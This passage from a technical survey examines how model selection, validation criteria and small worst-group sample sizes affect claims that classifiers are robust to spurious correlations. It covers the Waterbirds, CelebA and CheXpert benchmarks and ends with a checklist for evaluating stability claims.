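| Oracle model | 71.40 | 71.60 | 77.5 | 69.9 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM drops by 32 points and PI does not drop. Some of IRM's candidate models were evidently much more stable than others, but validating on data from the training environments could not identify them.

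PI is more sensitive to the choice of validation data than its Colored MNIST result suggests. On the reviews it lost 9.9 points, compared with 3.1 for ERM, whose accuracy was already low. Even the oracle model lost 7.6 points, so training with correct groups does not protect a classifier from poor model selection.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already raised this problem for methods that aim to work in new environments. It compared ERM with eight such methods under identical conditions, and carefully tuned ERM did about as well as the best of them. ERM's own score also depended on the selection rule, averaging 67.0% over seven data sets with validation data from the training environments and 63.8% when each training environment in turn served as the validation set. Colored MNIST, where ERM fell from 52.0% to 34.2%, accounts for about four fifths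 of that difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a selection rule should be part of any proposed method.

Delzer and Bender describe the results of later independent benchmarks as mixed, with ERM sometimes matching or beating the newer methods. Researchers also disagree about which validation data to use. *Moment Alignment* (2025) calls selection on test-environment data more realistic, because people are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from where it will be used.

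Labelled data from the environment where a model will be used can help train the model, for example by refitting its last layer, as well as choose its settings. A method that needs such data to choose its settings should therefore be compared with methods that train on the same data.

### Criteria for choosing a model

The criteria require different annotations. The third column shows which rule each criterion would choose in the two-feature example. The validation data come from $E_1$ and $E_2$ in every row except the second.

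| Criterion | Extra information needed | Choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | the spurious feature of every validation example | $x_1$ | annotation, and enough minority examples |
| Accuracy in the test environment | labelled data from that environment | $x_1$ | collecting the data, with no assurance about other environments |
| Worst-group accuracy over predicted groups | the spurious feature of a small sample | $x_1$ if the predictions are good | prediction errors, which matter most in small groups |
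| Accuracy on a held-out environment | the environment of each example | $x_2$ | an extra training run per environment |
| Worst-cluster accuracy | none | $x_1$ if the minority exceeds 20% of some cluster | clusters may follow the wrong feature |
| Worst-class accuracy | none | $x_2$ | misses features that harm all classes equally |
| Average accuracy | none | $x_2$ | rewards the spurious feature |

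Holding out an environment fails here because $x_2$ still predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in the harder of the two. It can work when the correlation reverses or disappears in one of the available environments.

Researchers often use the first criterion even for methods that train without group labels, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does for every method it compares. This makes the comparison uniform, but as we saw with JTT, someone without group labels may not be able to achieve these scores.

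In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) have an expert mark the spurious feature in only a few images from each class. They use a pretrained network to turn these images into vectors, then average the vectors for each value of the feature. They give every other image the value whose average vector is most similar to its own.

Inferred groups can be badly wrong for minority groups, where accuracy matters most. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, the task was to recognise smiling faces and the spurious feature was the opacity of a watermark. They inferred the groups with SpRAy. Only 20% of the 30 images in one inferred minority group belonged there, so accuracy on that group would mostly have measured performance on the majority.

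Worst-class accuracy needs only the ordinary labels, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it when there are no group labels. It can help when the minority belongs mainly to one class, as in CelebA, but the signal is weak. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so misclassifying all of them lowers that class's accuracy by only six points.

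Average accuracy is a reasonable criterion if the validation set is already balanced. In Waterbirds, half of the validation images show a bird on the wrong background, so a classifier that relies on the background gets a low average. On this dataset, POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, had a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% with annotated validation data and 89.3% when selected by average accuracy without group labels.

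When the validation data resemble the training data, a model can score well on them and still do poorly on a balanced test set. Delzer and Bender trained an ERM classifier to find cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, in a sample where the hospital nearly determined the label. The version they chose by average accuracy scored 99.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on a balanced test set.

### How uncertain a worst-group score is

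Worst-group accuracy often depends on very few examples. For an accuracy $\hat p$ measured on $n$ examples, the Wilson interval, a common 95% confidence interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \qquad \text{with } z = 1.96$$

If a classifier gets 40 out of 50 test examples right, its measured accuracy is 80% and the interval runs from 67% to 89%.

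The usual benchmarks have larger groups, but these are still too small to tell most methods apart. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so a score of 88.9% on them has an interval from 83.5% to 92.7%. Each of the two smallest test groups in Waterbirds has 642 images, and a score of 90% on one of them has an interval from 87.4% to 92.1%.

The "±" after a published score usually leaves out this uncertainty, because it measures how much the score varies between training runs tested on the same images. *SAGE* reports 89.5 ± 0.1 on Waterbirds, for instance, which does not mean that its accuracy on new birds is known to a tenth of a point. When two classifiers share a test set, counting the images that only one of them gets right gives a more precise comparison than looking at their separate intervals.

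Taking the minimum over groups also biases the score downwards, for the same reason that the worst of many random clusters looks worse than it is. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 50 test examples. The lowest measured accuracy is then, on average:

| Number of groups | Average of the lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 100 | 65% |

This bias is largest for classifiers that do equally well on all groups. If the true accuracies are instead 50% in one group and 90% in three others, the lowest score nearly always comes from the first group and averages about 50%. Worst-group accuracy can therefore understate the advantage of a stable classifier over an unstable one.

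One remedy is to find the worst group on half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. This removes the downward bias, although the result will be somewhat too high if the group chosen is not actually the worst. Publishing the size and accuracy of every group is simpler and lets readers judge for themselves.

Small groups are an even bigger problem in validation, where accuracy on them determines which model people use. Delzer and Bender deliberately worked with little data, so for four of their five data sets the validation split had 200 images, with only two in each minority group. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one classifier had a true accuracy of 80% on the group and another had 40%, the better one would score no higher than the other about 35% of the time.

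They chose models by average accuracy over four groups. In the version of each data set with two minority groups, classifying one more minority image correctly raises this average by 12.5 points, while classifying one more majority image correctly raises it by about 0.26 points.

The results were erratic. On the smiling task, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with the inferred ones, although the inferred labels contained many errors. Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely reason for such reversals, and call model selection on groups this small inherently unreliable.

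Garg and colleagues allow for sampling noise when they choose the depth of their classification tree. They measure the lowest validation accuracy over the groups the tree has formed, and accept a deeper tree unless this accuracy falls below the best so far by more than 1.96 standard errors. If the best accuracy is 85% and the worst group has 100 examples, the rule tolerates a drop of up to 7 percentage points. The rule needs no group labels, but it depends on the tree's groups resembling the real ones.

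### Testing on attributes hidden during training

A classifier may be stable with respect to the feature its developers balanced but still rely on another. Bao and colleagues checked for this in CelebA and ASK2ME by testing attributes that were not used in training.

Besides worst-group accuracy, they reported the mean accuracy over the groups, which is less sensitive to a single small group. On CelebA, PI's lead over group DRO is 2.79 points in worst-group accuracy but only 0.58 in mean accuracy. On ASK2ME, the leads are 6.81 and 5.57 points, so the ASK2ME result depends less on the measure.

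These tests are worth repeating on any data set with extra annotations, but the attributes are less hidden than they seem. Goatees and sideburns occur almost only on men, so a classifier chosen for its accuracy on blond men is partly protected against relying on them. Some of the groups are also tiny, as we saw with hats, which increases the downward bias of the minimum.

A more serious limit is that people can only test labelled attributes. When Delzer and Bender clustered the heat maps of a hair colour classifier trained on CelebA, the images often fell into groups by background colour instead of gender. Background colour seemed to correlate with hair colour in their sample, but CelebA has no labels for it, so they could not measure how much it affected accuracy. A classifier could do well on all 39 remaining attributes and still rely on an unlabelled feature such as background colour.

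### Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

The next table lists worst-group accuracies in per cent from recent papers. A † means that *SAGE* copied the number from an earlier paper, and a ‡ means that Garg and colleagues did. Unmarked numbers come from the reporting paper's own experiments. NCT is the classification tree of Garg and colleagues, and ExMap groups images by clustering heat maps.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
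|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 63.3‡ | 40.3‡ |
| ERM, as run for SAGE | none | 73.2 | 44.6 |
| JTT | none | – | 40.6† |
| NCT | none | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| XRM | none | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| POTER | none | 89.3 | – |
| SAGE | none | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| ExMap | none | 92.5‡ | 84.4‡ |
| SpurCon | a few examples | 87.1 | – |
| DFR, as run for SpurCon | predicted | 82.2 | – |
| JTT | validation | 86.7† | 81.1† |
| POTER | validation | 90.9 | – |
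| DFR | validation | 92.9† | 88.3† |
| HSFM | validation | 93.1 | 89.2 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7‡ | 89.3‡ |

Results copied from earlier papers may make a method look more dependable than it is. When Nadir and colleagues ran DFR on Waterbirds with predicted group labels, it scored 82.2% instead of the published 92.9%. On CelebA, *SAGE* tests a version of DFR that fits the last layer to a single balanced sample, without the usual averaging over ten samples or the penalty on weights. This version scored 62.8% instead of 88.3%. Neither experiment exactly repeats the original, but both show how much the score depends on details that are left out of results tables.

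The ERM baseline varies just as much. Its Waterbirds scores are 63.3% and 73.2% in this table, and 85.5% in the tuned comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

Many of the remaining differences are too small to interpret. ExMap reaches 92.5% without group labels and group DRO reaches 90.7% with all of them, but a gap of 1.8 points on groups of 642 images may be due to chance. I would use the table to rule out weak methods, not to rank the strong ones.

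### Do these benchmarks predict performance under real shifts?

In Waterbirds and CelebA, the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions, and researchers know which feature is spurious. Either condition may not hold when people deploy a classifier at a new hospital or in another country.

Results on broader benchmarks give more reason for caution. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collects shifts that arose in practice, such as tissue images from a new hospital and camera-trap photographs from new locations. SubpopBench, a 2023 benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, covers several kinds of change in a population's make-up. Existing methods improved on ERM under some of these changes, including spurious correlations, but not under others, such as attribute values missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues also found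 that worst-class accuracy was surprisingly effective for choosing models when group labels are unavailable.

Medical images show how rankings can change. Nadir and colleagues compared several methods on Waterbirds and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays where the task was to recognise a collapsed lung and the spurious feature was the presence of a medical device. "Reweighted baseline" is a logistic regression on the output of a frozen pretrained network, with extra weight on small groups. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

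| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted baseline | 79.4 | 71.0 |
| JTT | 84.5 | 57.3 |
| DFR | 82.2 | 58.6 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 | 73.0 |

JTT beats the simple baseline by 5 points on Waterbirds but loses to it by 14 on the chest X-rays in CheXpert. Pretraining probably explains much of this reversal, because on CheXpert the baseline and SpurCon used a network pretrained on medical images, while JTT and DFR used one pretrained on ImageNet. For an X-ray classifier, a suitable pretrained network may matter more than the choice between methods that do well on Waterbirds.

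Another result from the same paper shows that a very low worst-group accuracy need not come from a spurious feature. On ISIC 2020, a collection of skin lesion images, an ordinary logistic regression had an average accuracy of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. So few of these lesions are malignant that a classifier could get both accuracies by calling almost everything benign. Yet this classifier scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 86.3% of the time. Much of the failure may therefore come from the threshold for predicting "malignant" rather than from the spurious feature, which was the presence of rulers in the images.

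Delzer and Bender also found that a method that does well on most data sets can do poorly on another. Their best method overall adds copies of training images edited to change only the spurious feature. It had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine tests. But on one version of the tissue images from two hospitals, it left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%.

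Waterbirds and CelebA are therefore useful first tests, but a good score on them is weak evidence that a classifier will work well at a new hospital. Testing it on a few hundred labelled examples from that hospital would give stronger evidence.

### When an unstable feature is worth keeping

All of these measures give better scores to classifiers that ignore unstable features, but in an environment like $E_2$, ignoring $x_2$ lowers accuracy by 10 points. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping such features and learning how to use them in each new environment. The method needs no labels from the new environment because it uses a stable classifier's predictions as provisional labels.

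The two-feature example shows why this can work. Let $p$ be the unknown share of examples in the new environment where $x_2$ equals the label. We know from training that $x_1$ is right 80% of the time. If the features are independent given the label, they agree with each other in a share

$$a = 0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{a - 0.2}{0.6}$$

We can measure $a$ without any labels. In the test environment the features agree in 26% of examples, which gives $p = 0.1$. Since $x_2$ is wrong 90% of the time, answering the opposite of $x_2$ is 90% accurate, compared with 80% for $x_1$. If $p$ were between 0.2 and 0.8, we would follow $x_1$ as before.

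With 100 unlabelled examples, the estimate of $p$ has a standard error of about 0.07. This is precise enough to show that $x_2$ is unreliable as it stands, but hardly precise enough to justify predicting the opposite of what $x_2$ indicates. About 400 examples would halve the standard error.

The calculation fails if the features are not independent given the label. In a blurred photograph, for example, a classifier may misjudge both the animal and the background. The calculation also fails if $x_1$ is less reliable in the new environment than in training, which the agreement rate alone cannot show.

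Keeping an unstable feature therefore makes sense if plenty of unlabelled data arrive from one environment at a time, the stable feature is well tested, and someone can repeat the estimate when conditions change. If examples come one by one from unknown environments, using $x_1$ alone is safer. Some features should stay out of the model however well they predict, such as a patient's ethnicity where it has no bearing on the diagnosis.

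### A checklist for claims of stability

1. Find out which environments or groups the claim covers. "Stable" means little without them, and accuracy on known groups does not extend to new ones.
2. Check where the validation data came from and which criterion chose the model. If the choice used group labels or test-environment data, count these as part of the method's cost.
3. Look for the number of test examples in the worst group, and work out an interval if the paper gives none. With 50 examples, a difference of 10 points may be chance.
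4. Ask for the accuracy on every group as well as the minimum, especially if there are many small groups.
5. See whether ERM had the same pretrained network and as much tuning as the new method, and whether the authors ran the baselines or copied their scores.
6. Look for a direct test of reliance, such as changing only the suspected feature and counting how many predictions change.
7. Look for results on attributes that played no part in training or validation, and consider which likely shortcuts nobody recorded.
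8. Prefer evidence from an environment that no one used to develop the method. If the classifier is for a particular hospital, test it on labelled data from that hospital before relying on it, and again when its equipment or patients change.
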